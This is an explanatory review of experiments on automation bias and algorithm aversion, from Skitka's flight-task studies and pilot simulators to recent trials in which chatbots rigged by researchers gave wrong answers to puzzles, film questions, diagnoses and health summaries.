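A student who obeyed every message and did nothing else would have scored 88. The aided students scored 88.67, so they gained less than one point from having gauges and a map that were always right. Lehner and colleagues' analysis predicts such a result for people who have little ability to tell good advice from bad. These students could have told the difference by checking the gauges and map, but most of them often failed to do so.

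### Relying on an aid despite doubting it

Overestimating the aid does not seem to explain the aided students' overreliance, because on average they underestimated it. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. Expecting it to miss 19% of events gave them good reason to watch the gauges, yet they missed 41% of the events it did not announce.

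The aided students had no better joystick control than the unaided students and found the work just as hard, so they don't appear to have used the time they saved in a way that would excuse their reliance on the aid. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can rely on an aid too much without overestimating it.

This doesn't show that trust had no effect. The students gave their estimates at the end, and they may have had a higher opinion of the aid at the start. Those who believed that it made them more accurate, or that they could leave responsibility to it, followed more of its wrong instructions (correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7). Skitka is inconsistent about how errors relate to perceived reliability. In her table, students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions appear to have made fewer errors, as one would expect if trust caused errors, but in her summary she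 states the opposite.

### Failing to look and failing to see

A student who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. To find out which was more likely, Skitka asked other students to make decisions on paper. In one scenario, 70 students imagined they were pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times. Each time, Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, for example 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges.

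She scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group did not favour the computer. They usually chose the more reliable source, but individuals did have preferences. Students' most common average scores were +0.33 and −0.33, or twelve choices one way and six the other.

Skitka obtained similar averages for a scenario about a car and one about a nuclear reactor, but these showed a preference for action. The average was +0.36 when only the computer indicated that the reactor should be shut down, and −0.38 when only the gauges did. The wrong instructions in the flight experiment also called for action, so some students may have obeyed because they preferred acting to waiting.

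Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look at other information. The scenarios support this only indirectly. They show that students had no general belief that computers are more reliable than gauges, but the students had both readings on the page in front of them and no joystick to handle.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it for 42 students, while the other 14 worked without an aid. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis.

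The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, as Skitka would have expected, but the other 11 had. Students who rejected the diagnosis had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who accepted it had spent no longer than before.

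Manzey and colleagues suspected that these 11 students had looked without taking in what they saw. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they stopped the simulation after the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

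Three of the four who misreported the readings remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked.

Only one of the 11 students knowingly preferred the aid to contrary evidence, which of the three explanations is the closest to excessive trust. The sample is small, but the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's argument that attention plays a central part. It also shows why telling people to check may not be enough, since a person can complete every step of a check and still miss the error.

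Some of the students' neglect was sensible. Over the first experiment's three sessions with the aid, they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful, but still opened about 93% of those they needed. They skipped more of the necessary steps when a diagnosis was complicated to verify. There was only limited support for Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. Students whose aid had also carried out the repairs did not improve at controlling the system by hand, while the other aided students did. All the groups kept their ability to diagnose faults.

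In the second experiment, half the students saw the aid fail at the start. Only two of those 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The early failure also made trust fall sharply, then recover slowly as the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses. Measuring trust alone would have suggested that the effect of the failure was wearing off, but these students continued to check carefully. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who saw no early failure.

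### The engine fire that wasn't

Pilots made similar errors in a simulator. In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who were used to cockpits with electronic displays. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, a message indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs that would accompany a real fire.

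Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine in response to the false message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots may not have realised that they had broken their own rule. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who remembers other signs of fire can sincerely believe that she confirmed the warning before acting. The students who remembered a normal flow of nitrogen seem to have made the same kind of mistake. If people's memories change to match a machine's output, interviews after an accident may be unreliable evidence of what they checked.

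In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier argues that electronic cockpits require pilots to rely less on intuition and more on analysis. On this view, pilots have to work out whether all the information on the displays fits together, and can't just recognise a familiar pattern, such as a fire warning they have practised responding to.

The simulator may have made the pilots more willing to believe the message. They train for emergencies in simulators, where a fire warning usually means that the instructor has simulated a fire, and shutting down a simulated engine endangers nobody. According to Aviation Today, pilots who see an unexpected message may also suspect that they have missed something before they suspect a fault in the computer. Either explanation could account for the pilots' actions, but not for their memories of signs that weren't there.

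Another simulation compared paper checklists with automatic ones. Aviation Today reports that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes what appears to be the same simulation, in which crews had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged. Pilots have to look at the instruments to complete a paper checklist, but an automatic one can remove the reason to look, so designers who intend to save the crew work may unintentionally remove a check.

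### Ways to make people check

Skitka tested only individuals in the experiment with 100 events, so she ran another to see whether a second person would help. She tested 144 students, 48 alone and the rest in pairs, and found no significant difference between pairs and individuals. Across all conditions, they missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

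One explanation is social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a task. Another is that the partners were busy with other work, since one student flew while the other did 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. A parallel study with pilots at NASA also found automation bias in crews of two, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Skitka also varied what she told the students. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group also had to verify the instructions, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of each group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

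Neither the word nor the order to verify made a difference. The students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who only knew that they could check. That is about a third fewer, but they still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, perhaps because it is easier to remember to doubt a message than to notice that one is missing.

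In the engine-fire study, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation, however, checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students and pilots. A sense of responsibility may make people check, or careful people may be more likely both to check and to feel responsible. Since imposed accountability had no significant effect, it is hard to assume that employers could get the same results by demanding it.

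### What people expect before they start

Other experiments test what people believe about computers in general, rather than how they monitor an aid they already have. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, showed 84 people advice and told them that it came either from a human adviser or from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. People judged the expert system more objective and more rational, even though the arguments were the same. They also thought the problem was easier when the advice appeared as a list of rules and supposedly came from an expert system.

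This is direct evidence that people believed computers were objective, which might help explain why they trusted them. But people can consider an adviser objective without thinking it is right.

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe a more direct test of whether people expect computers to be accurate. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. Some expected help from a computer program and others from a previous participant, and the researchers told both groups that the help would be imperfect. Before starting, students predicted that the program would make about 14 errors in 200 (93% accuracy) and the person about 46 (77%).

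Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that automation is nearly perfect. More recent evidence contradicts the idea that people generally expect more of machines than of other people. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, ran an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told participants that their support came from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI system, then the novice, and their estimates of reliability followed the same order.

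The two results are compatible. Dzindolet and colleagues compared a program with a previous participant, who was presumably another novice. In both experiments people expected a machine to do better than an untrained person. Rieger and colleagues added an expert, whom people trusted more than the machine. But the experiments also differed in other ways that may matter. People may think of AI differently from a program that detects contrast, and they may want a human to read an X-ray.

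People can expect a computer to be more accurate than another person and still trust their own judgment over the computer's. In a related experiment, Dzindolet's team showed students the program's answer only after they had recorded their own. At the end, the students chose whether to be paid for the program's answers or their own in ten random trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Among students who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

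Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment explained that they trusted the program less than themselves. Others felt that they should earn their reward by their own work, although this reason was more common when the alternative was another person's answers. Choosing their own answers also cost them little. A student who was right 80% of the time would lose an average of only 50 cents by rejecting a program that was right 90% of the time. This is still some of the clearest evidence against the claim that people simply assumed computers were more accurate than themselves, because students could expect a program to be excellent, learn that it had beaten them, and still prefer their own judgement.

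### How one mistake can end reliance

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion. They asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and either their own or another person's. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore make errors, were less willing to choose it than people who had not. This was true even when they had seen it do better than the human.

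Quartz reports an experiment by Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol of the University of Wisconsin on how people react to a single mistake. They asked 160 undergraduates to forecast the scheduling of hospital operating rooms, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist. After seven of the 14 trials, the students received bad advice. Reliance on the computer then fell from about 70% of the time to less than 45%, while reliance on the human specialist fell by only about 5%.

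The students had reported equal trust in both advisers at the start, so a higher opinion of the computer can't be the whole explanation. They may have had different ideas about why each adviser might be wrong. Suppose a student thinks there is an 80% chance that the computer works properly and is right 99% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is badly designed and right only 60% of the time. She expects it to be right 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 91% of the time. Then it makes a mistake. The chance that it is badly designed is now

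(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.91

and she expects it to be right only 64% of the time. Now suppose she also expects a human specialist to be right 91% of the time, but thinks that the true figure is either 93% or 89%, with equal chances. After one mistake, she still expects the specialist to be right about 91% of the time. Mistakes are normal for a specialist, so one more tells her very little.

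A sharp drop in reliance can therefore be a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it is a mistake if the beliefs behind it are wrong. Forecasts are uncertain, so even a well-designed system will sometimes miss. Prahl similarly argues that people are used to the nearly flawless machines that process their card payments and expect the same of machines that make forecasts. This does not fully explain Dietvorst's experiments, in which people rejected the algorithm even though they could see that it was doing better than the human.

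Rieger and colleagues found no such difference between people and machines. Participants' trust fell after failures and recovered when the support became perfect again, and they forgave the AI system, the expert and the novice equally. The calculation would predict this result if people now expect AI to make mistakes, as they expect people to. But the tasks also differed, and one experiment can't show that attitudes have changed since Prahl and Van Swol's students made their forecasts.

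### Why people rely too much and too little

Automation bias usually arises when people have not noticed an error, and algorithm aversion when they have, so the two are compatible even though they seem contradictory. In Skitka's flight task, nothing drew participants' attention to a missed gauge, whereas people in a forecasting experiment learn how each forecast turned out.

Nearly everyone who uses an aid with a 10% error rate will encounter an error within 30 uses. But if people notice only one error in five, more than half of them will think the aid has made none. A person could therefore follow the aid's wrong advice for weeks, then abandon it the day she notices an error. Others may keep using it, as did the students who saw Manzey's aid fail early, though they checked it more carefully.

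The order of events also affects how much people rely on a program. When students in Dzindolet's experiment saw the program's answer before giving their own, they made errors in 27% of cases where it was wrong and 13% of cases where it was right. The researchers interpreted the higher error rate as a sign of too much reliance on the program. When students answered first and later chose whose answers would earn the reward, they relied on it too little. People who have already committed to an answer have a position to defend, and the reward made reliance a deliberate choice.

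But the 27% and 13% do not by themselves establish overreliance. Anyone who pays attention to useful advice will make more errors when it is wrong. The programs in that experiment were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Suppose the same error rates applied to each. With the best program, students would be wrong in

0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 14.4%

of cases, when simply agreeing with it every time would have made them wrong in 10%. They would have relied on it too little. With the worst program they would be wrong in 18.6% of cases, far fewer than the 40% they would get by always agreeing.

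People who can't reliably tell good advice from bad will accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. Researchers will find overreliance if they plant wrong advice and count how often people accept it, and underreliance if they offer a superior algorithm and count how often people refuse it. In both cases they may be observing ordinary people who judge advice poorly. If so, raising or lowering those people's trust would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

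### How far the results reach

Most participants were students, who worked for course credit or a small payment and had little to lose by making an error. The engine-fire study shows that experienced pilots are also vulnerable, but it did not measure how often they make such errors in service. The sessions were also short. Manzey and colleagues point out that their experiments tried to produce within hours the complacency and loss of skill that develop over months or years at work. With 14 students in each group, their first experiment could not reliably distinguish an error rate of 36% from one of 50%.

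Failures were also far more common than in most working systems. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, while an aircraft system may run for thousands of hours between failures. People would probably be even less prepared for such a rare failure than these students were, so the experiments may understate the chance of missing it.

The experiments may also overstate the total harm. If the aid failed once in 10,000 events and raised the chance of a correct response to each of the others by 0.127, it would add about 1,270 correct responses for every failure. It would be worth having even if people missed every failure, unless missing one was more than about 1,270 times as bad as an ordinary error. A missed engine fire could be that bad, unlike a missed gauge reading on a student's screen.

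The students were also told that their gauges were always right, a guarantee that working operators lack. This made their errors easy to count, because anyone who followed the aid against a gauge was wrong. The pilots of Air France 447, by contrast, had unreliable airspeed readings and a correct stall warning at the same time. A pilot who believes the automation over an instrument may be making a reasonable guess about which has failed.

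## Experiments in which generative AI gives wrong advice

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has nothing at hand that would contradict a wrong answer. To find out whether people notice the errors anyway, experimenters plant wrong answers and count how often people adopt them. Two figures from one such study, 80% and 73%, have circulated widely as the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that people accept. Both are real results, but they are percentages of different things, and neither is the percentage of errors that the chatbot caused.

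### A chatbot rigged to be wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

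Participants solved seven puzzles, reworded so that people who knew the originals would not recognise them. Some had a chatbot (GPT-4o, a model from 2024), which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles for which they never opened it. The average of the last two figures is about 51%, so people solved slightly more puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none.

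### What the 80% and the 73% are shares of

In the first experiment, the chatbot was set to be wrong on some puzzles. People opened it for 52.8% of those puzzles, and when they did, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time, which is the source of the 80% figure. They therefore gave its wrong answer on 42% of all those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

Across all three experiments, people followed the AI's wrong answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. These figures include conditions in which people had a deadline or received payment and feedback.

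Many of the people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have been wrong without it. It gave the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, and people working alone were wrong 54% of the time. If those who opened the chatbot would otherwise have done about as well as people working alone, then about 54 of every 100 who saw a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. In fact 80 of every 100 adopted it, so the chatbot added about 26 errors. This fits the overall result, since people opened the chatbot for about half the puzzles and, when it was set to be wrong, scored 14 percentage points lower than people working alone.

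### Deadlines, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The deadline did not make them more likely to follow wrong advice. After opening the chatbot, people with a deadline followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people without one. They followed correct advice less often (67.4% against 80.3%), possibly because some ran out of time before they could enter it. The deadline also made the puzzles harder. When each person had to solve one without the chatbot, 32.6% of those with a deadline succeeded, compared with 46.9% of the others. The chatbot's accuracy mattered about equally with and without a deadline. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with a deadline solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% for those without one.

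In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were not simply more suspicious of the chatbot. Their reliance had better resolution, because it varied more with whether the advice was right.

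Participants who received payment and feedback still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. Payment and feedback raised accuracy without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, but accuracy with a wrong chatbot rose only from 30.7% to 45.5%. The gap therefore grew from about 12 points to 19, as people who try hard enough to solve a puzzle themselves lose more when they get bad advice. Across all the puzzles where they had the chatbot, these participants solved 63.3%, no more than they solved without it.

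Shaw and Nave gave payment and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. Two other studies varied them separately. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In an experiment with 812 people, some gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Payment had a modest effect on people with access to the chatbot. Those who were paid consulted it for 4.93 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.44 for those who weren't, and their accuracy was 17% rather than 10%.

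Feedback had a larger effect in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two models were about equally persuasive. The tasks differ too much to compare these effects exactly, but feedback seems to account for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

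### Surrender or a reasonable expectation

Shaw and Nave found what they call "cognitive surrender", which is adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem that a person is still thinking about.

However, they measured only people's answers, not how people reached them. They counted a person as surrendering if she opened the chatbot, saw a wrong answer and gave it as her own. That would include someone who worked through the puzzle, fell for the tempting answer and then found that the chatbot agreed. The figure would leave out someone who copied a correct answer without reading the explanation. Manzey and colleagues' experiments showed that accepting a wrong answer doesn't prove that a person failed to check it.

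Another, simpler explanation is that real chatbots seldom fail puzzles like these, and the participants had no reason to think that someone had rigged this chatbot. Suppose a participant expected it to be right 95% of the time and knew that she solved about 46% of such puzzles herself. By Lehner and colleagues' analysis, she should have accepted every answer unless she could tell the good ones from the bad. Even if she had known that the chatbot was right only half the time, copying every answer would not have lowered her score on average.

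Checking might not have been worthwhile even for the people who were paid. Suppose an online participant values her time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second, and a check catches 80% of errors. If she expects the chatbot to be wrong 5% of the time, a check earns her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 cents, leaving aside the lottery, which is worth about two and a half seconds of her time. If she knows it is wrong half the time, a check earns her 8 cents, which is worth 24 seconds. Her belief about the error rate matters far more than the 20 cents, which may be why feedback is so effective.

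Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a person may do well to defer to a better system. Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following AI advice is usually rational, and they tried to rule out this explanation by making the advice nearly always wrong. They argue that following such advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person can know beforehand. Three newer models they tried (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so a person could reasonably expect a chatbot to know about films.

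Their most striking result is ambiguous in the same way. In their first two experiments, people without a chatbot answered "I don't know" to 36% and 44% of the questions, while people with one did so for only 6% and 3%. The people with a chatbot may have failed to recognise their ignorance, or they may have thought that they had just looked the answer up.

How people react to errors is better evidence for deciding between the two readings. If people follow a chatbot because they expect it to be right, they should follow it less once they learn that it isn't. Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to be high in the early conversations and fell only when people had evidence that the model was wrong. The increase in rejections in Shaw and Nave's third experiment is also consistent with this explanation, but participants who received feedback still followed 58% of the wrong advice they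 saw.

Some of that 58% is also what a reasonable person would do. Suppose she starts out 99% sure that the chatbot is a normal one that solves 97% of such puzzles, and allows a 1% chance that it is right only half the time. After one wrong answer, the chance that she has the bad chatbot is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.03) = 0.14

and after two wrong answers it is 0.74. Only six of the seven puzzles came with the chatbot, and it was wrong on about three of them. A participant who consulted it for some of the six might have seen one or two errors by the end, and the 58% includes advice that people followed before they had seen any.

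Reasonable expectations therefore explain most of these results without supposing that people stopped thinking. Some may have, though, since checking the answer by adding $1.10 to 10 cents takes only a few seconds. A reasonable expectation also doesn't protect people from wrong advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the people who received no feedback kept being persuaded by a model that was never right.

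### Confidence before and after advice

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Their accuracy was only about 5 points higher, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 19 for those working alone. Their confidence did not reliably fall as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

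The film questions produced a more extreme result. Among people who were not paid for accuracy, those without the chatbot had an average confidence of 29.6% and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. Those with the chatbot had an average confidence of 75.9% and were right 10% of the time.

A person who is confident in an answer may be confident in the chatbot, in herself, or in both. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked participants to rate their confidence in each separately, from 1 to 7, before and after every task. Participants planned four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip. Everyone received the same advice from GPT-4, but the researchers had removed a key step from each plan.

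In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the advice. They tended to ask for it when they had more confidence in AI and less in themselves. Confidence in AI then rose among those who had asked, while self-confidence rose among those who had declined. In the second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would receive advice. The advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and their own planning. Because the assignment was random, the advice must have caused the increase, whereas in the first study people who asked for advice may have differed from the others to begin with.

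People who chose the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step, even though the task screen warned them that AI can make mistakes and the most complete plan for each event would win $10. A missing step is harder to catch than a wrong answer because nothing on the page looks wrong. The planners had to think of the step themselves, which is work that people often use a chatbot to avoid. Their failure resembles the omission errors in Skitka's flight task.

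### Physicians with flawed advice

Doctors might be expected to reject more errors in diagnostic advice than most people do in advice about puzzles, because they know their subject better. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The trial ran from June to August 2025 at several medical institutions in Pakistan, and all the physicians had training in AI. Some received advice containing errors and others received advice without them. Both groups were free to ignore it.

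The abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial comparing physicians given flawed AI advice with physicians given error-free AI advice. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the group with flawed advice scored 14 points lower. Flawed advice also lowered the accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnosis by 18.3 points. The newsletter attributes the 14-point difference to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI. The trial measures the difference between good and bad advice, and can't show how either group would have done without AI.

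Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Accuracy was 39.5 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with a right one, but only 14.3 points lower than with no chatbot. Similarly, if error-free advice helped the physicians, flawed advice harmed them by less than the 14-point difference between the two kinds of advice.

The newsletter also concludes that training can't solve the problem. The trial shows that physicians with AI training are vulnerable, but it included no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse.

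### Wrong answers accepted and right ones rejected

A study that gives people only wrong advice can't detect whether they reject good advice. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for both acceptance of wrong advice and rejection of good advice in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*. Three US physicians reviewed 315 cases that included medical images. For each case, they ranked three unlabelled answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search and clinical calculators, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The models made the errors themselves; the researchers didn't plant them.

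Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if a physician ranked it first. Their overreliance rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that came first, and their aversion rate is the share of its correct answers that did not:

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ranked first (overreliance) | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Correct answers not ranked first (aversion) | 4.6% | 52.9% |

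The physicians seem to have overrelied on the two versions to a similar extent, but to have rejected far more correct answers from the version without tools. The ranking may have caused much of that difference. Physicians could rank only one answer first per case, and they nearly always chose the one from o3 with tools when it was correct. If o3 without tools was also correct, its answer had to rank lower, and the study counted this as aversion even if the physician thought both answers were right.

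The overreliance figures have a similar problem. When all three answers were wrong, physicians still had to rank one first. A physician who merely thought an answer the least bad would appear to trust it. Ranking the answers at random would give 33% overreliance and 67% aversion, so the physicians had some ability to tell good answers from bad. But the 23.9% overreliance rate doesn't measure how often they would have acted on wrong advice.

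Another AI model compared the answers from the version with tools with the reference answers and judged only 34.9% of them right. The researchers chose o3, a model from 2025, because it showed which tools it used. Physicians preferred its reasoning in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature and guidelines. There were only three physicians, so one person's habits could change the results considerably.

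### Habitual users and faulty health summaries

Patients also use AI to interpret medical documents. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed people a hospital's discharge instructions beside a summary by GPT-4o. Some summaries were accurate, while others had medical details altered in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. The first experiment had 338 students, and the second had 563 online workers. Participants answered questions about how much they depended on generative AI, and later rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale.

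In the second experiment, people with average dependency trusted the AI only 0.20 points more when the summary was accurate. The first experiment's figure of 2.1 points is probably not comparable, because its wide margin of error suggests that it describes someone with a dependency score of zero, which is below the scale's minimum.

The two experiments agree better on the effect of dependency. Each additional point of dependency reduced the difference in trust between accurate and faulty summaries by 0.40 points in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second. The most dependent users' trust therefore had the poorest resolution. In the second experiment, the fitted line predicts that someone one point above average in dependency would trust the faulty summaries 0.26 points more than the accurate ones. Inattention alone would eliminate the difference rather than reverse it, so the prediction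 may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, or from careless answers by workers who earned 50 cents.

The researchers assigned the summaries at random, but they did not assign how much people depended on AI, so the experiments can't show that using AI made people less discerning. People may instead come to depend on AI because they find medical text hard to judge. In the first experiment, the questions about trust and the questions about dependency overlapped so much that the analysis could not establish that they measured different things. Neither experiment recorded whether anyone would have acted on a faulty summary.

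The participants could check the summary against the original text beside it, much as Skitka's participants could check the gauges. For half of them, the researchers bolded key passages of the summary, including the altered ones. The bolding made no significant difference; similarly, the word "Verify" had made none in Skitka's experiment.

### Why these rates can't be ranked against older ones

The results for conventional aids are of similar size. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category for the image, with no generated explanation. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

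| Experiment | How often the aid was wrong | What people could check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight task | 6% of events had a wrong instruction | Gauges and a map that were always right | Students followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Once, after 18 correct diagnoses | Readings they could open | 43% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis |
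| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | The image itself | Least experienced readers: 20% correct with wrong suggestions, 80% with right ones. Most experienced: 46% and 82% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half the puzzles | Their own reasoning | People followed 80% of the wrong answers they saw |
| Jones and colleagues, without feedback | Every time | Their own reasoning | The model persuaded people 48% of the time |

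Skitka's aid added more errors than Shaw and Nave's chatbot, although people followed the chatbot's wrong advice more often (80% compared with 65%). Skitka's students made almost no errors on the same events when they worked without the aid, so the aid caused nearly all of their 65 errors in every 100. The chatbot added about 26 in every 100.

The figures also cover different people. Shaw and Nave's 80% includes only people who chose to open the chatbot, and they presumably wanted help. Skitka's students received the aid's messages whether they wanted them or not.

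Students who accepted the flight aid's wrong advice had usually failed to check it, since they could have found the error by looking at a gauge. Someone who can't solve a puzzle may check the chatbot's explanation as carefully as she can and still not see what is wrong with it. The students also had to divide their attention between several jobs, which the puzzle-solvers did not.

An aid that is right 18 times before its first failure gives people good reason to relax. They have more chances to become suspicious of a chatbot that is wrong half the time, but only if they can recognise an error or someone points it out.

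Even studies that look only at AI advice measure different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier experiments by how they introduced errors and what they recorded. Their measures range from whether people accepted a wrong prediction to the quality of people's finished work. To rank a chatbot against a conventional aid, an experimenter would have to make both give the same wrong answers at the same rate, to similar people with the same means of checking them. The experiment would also need a group with no aid.

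## Experiments on what makes generated answers believable

Researchers have compared generated answers with each other, changing one feature at a time, such as whether an answer comes with an explanation or sounds unsure. The results show which features people respond to, though older machines also have some of them, such as a voice. Researchers have seldom tested a chatbot against a conventional aid that makes the same errors.

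### The randomness a user never sees

A chatbot's answers vary because the model draws its words at random, but a person who asks a question once sees only one draw. For example, one aid for yes-or-no questions might answer 80 of every 100 questions correctly and always give the same answer to the same question. Another might have an 80% chance of being right each time anyone asks it anything. Someone who asks 100 questions once each will get about 80 right answers from either aid, and can't tell which one she is using.

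The difference appears if she asks every question twice. The fixed aid repeats all its answers, including the 20 wrong ones, so its two answers always agree but are right only 80% of the time. The random aid gives two right answers to about 64 questions, two wrong answers to about 4, and one of each to about 32. When its two answers agree, they are right in about 64 cases out of 68, or 94%. Randomness can therefore help a user who sees it, because she can tell which answers to check when they disagree.

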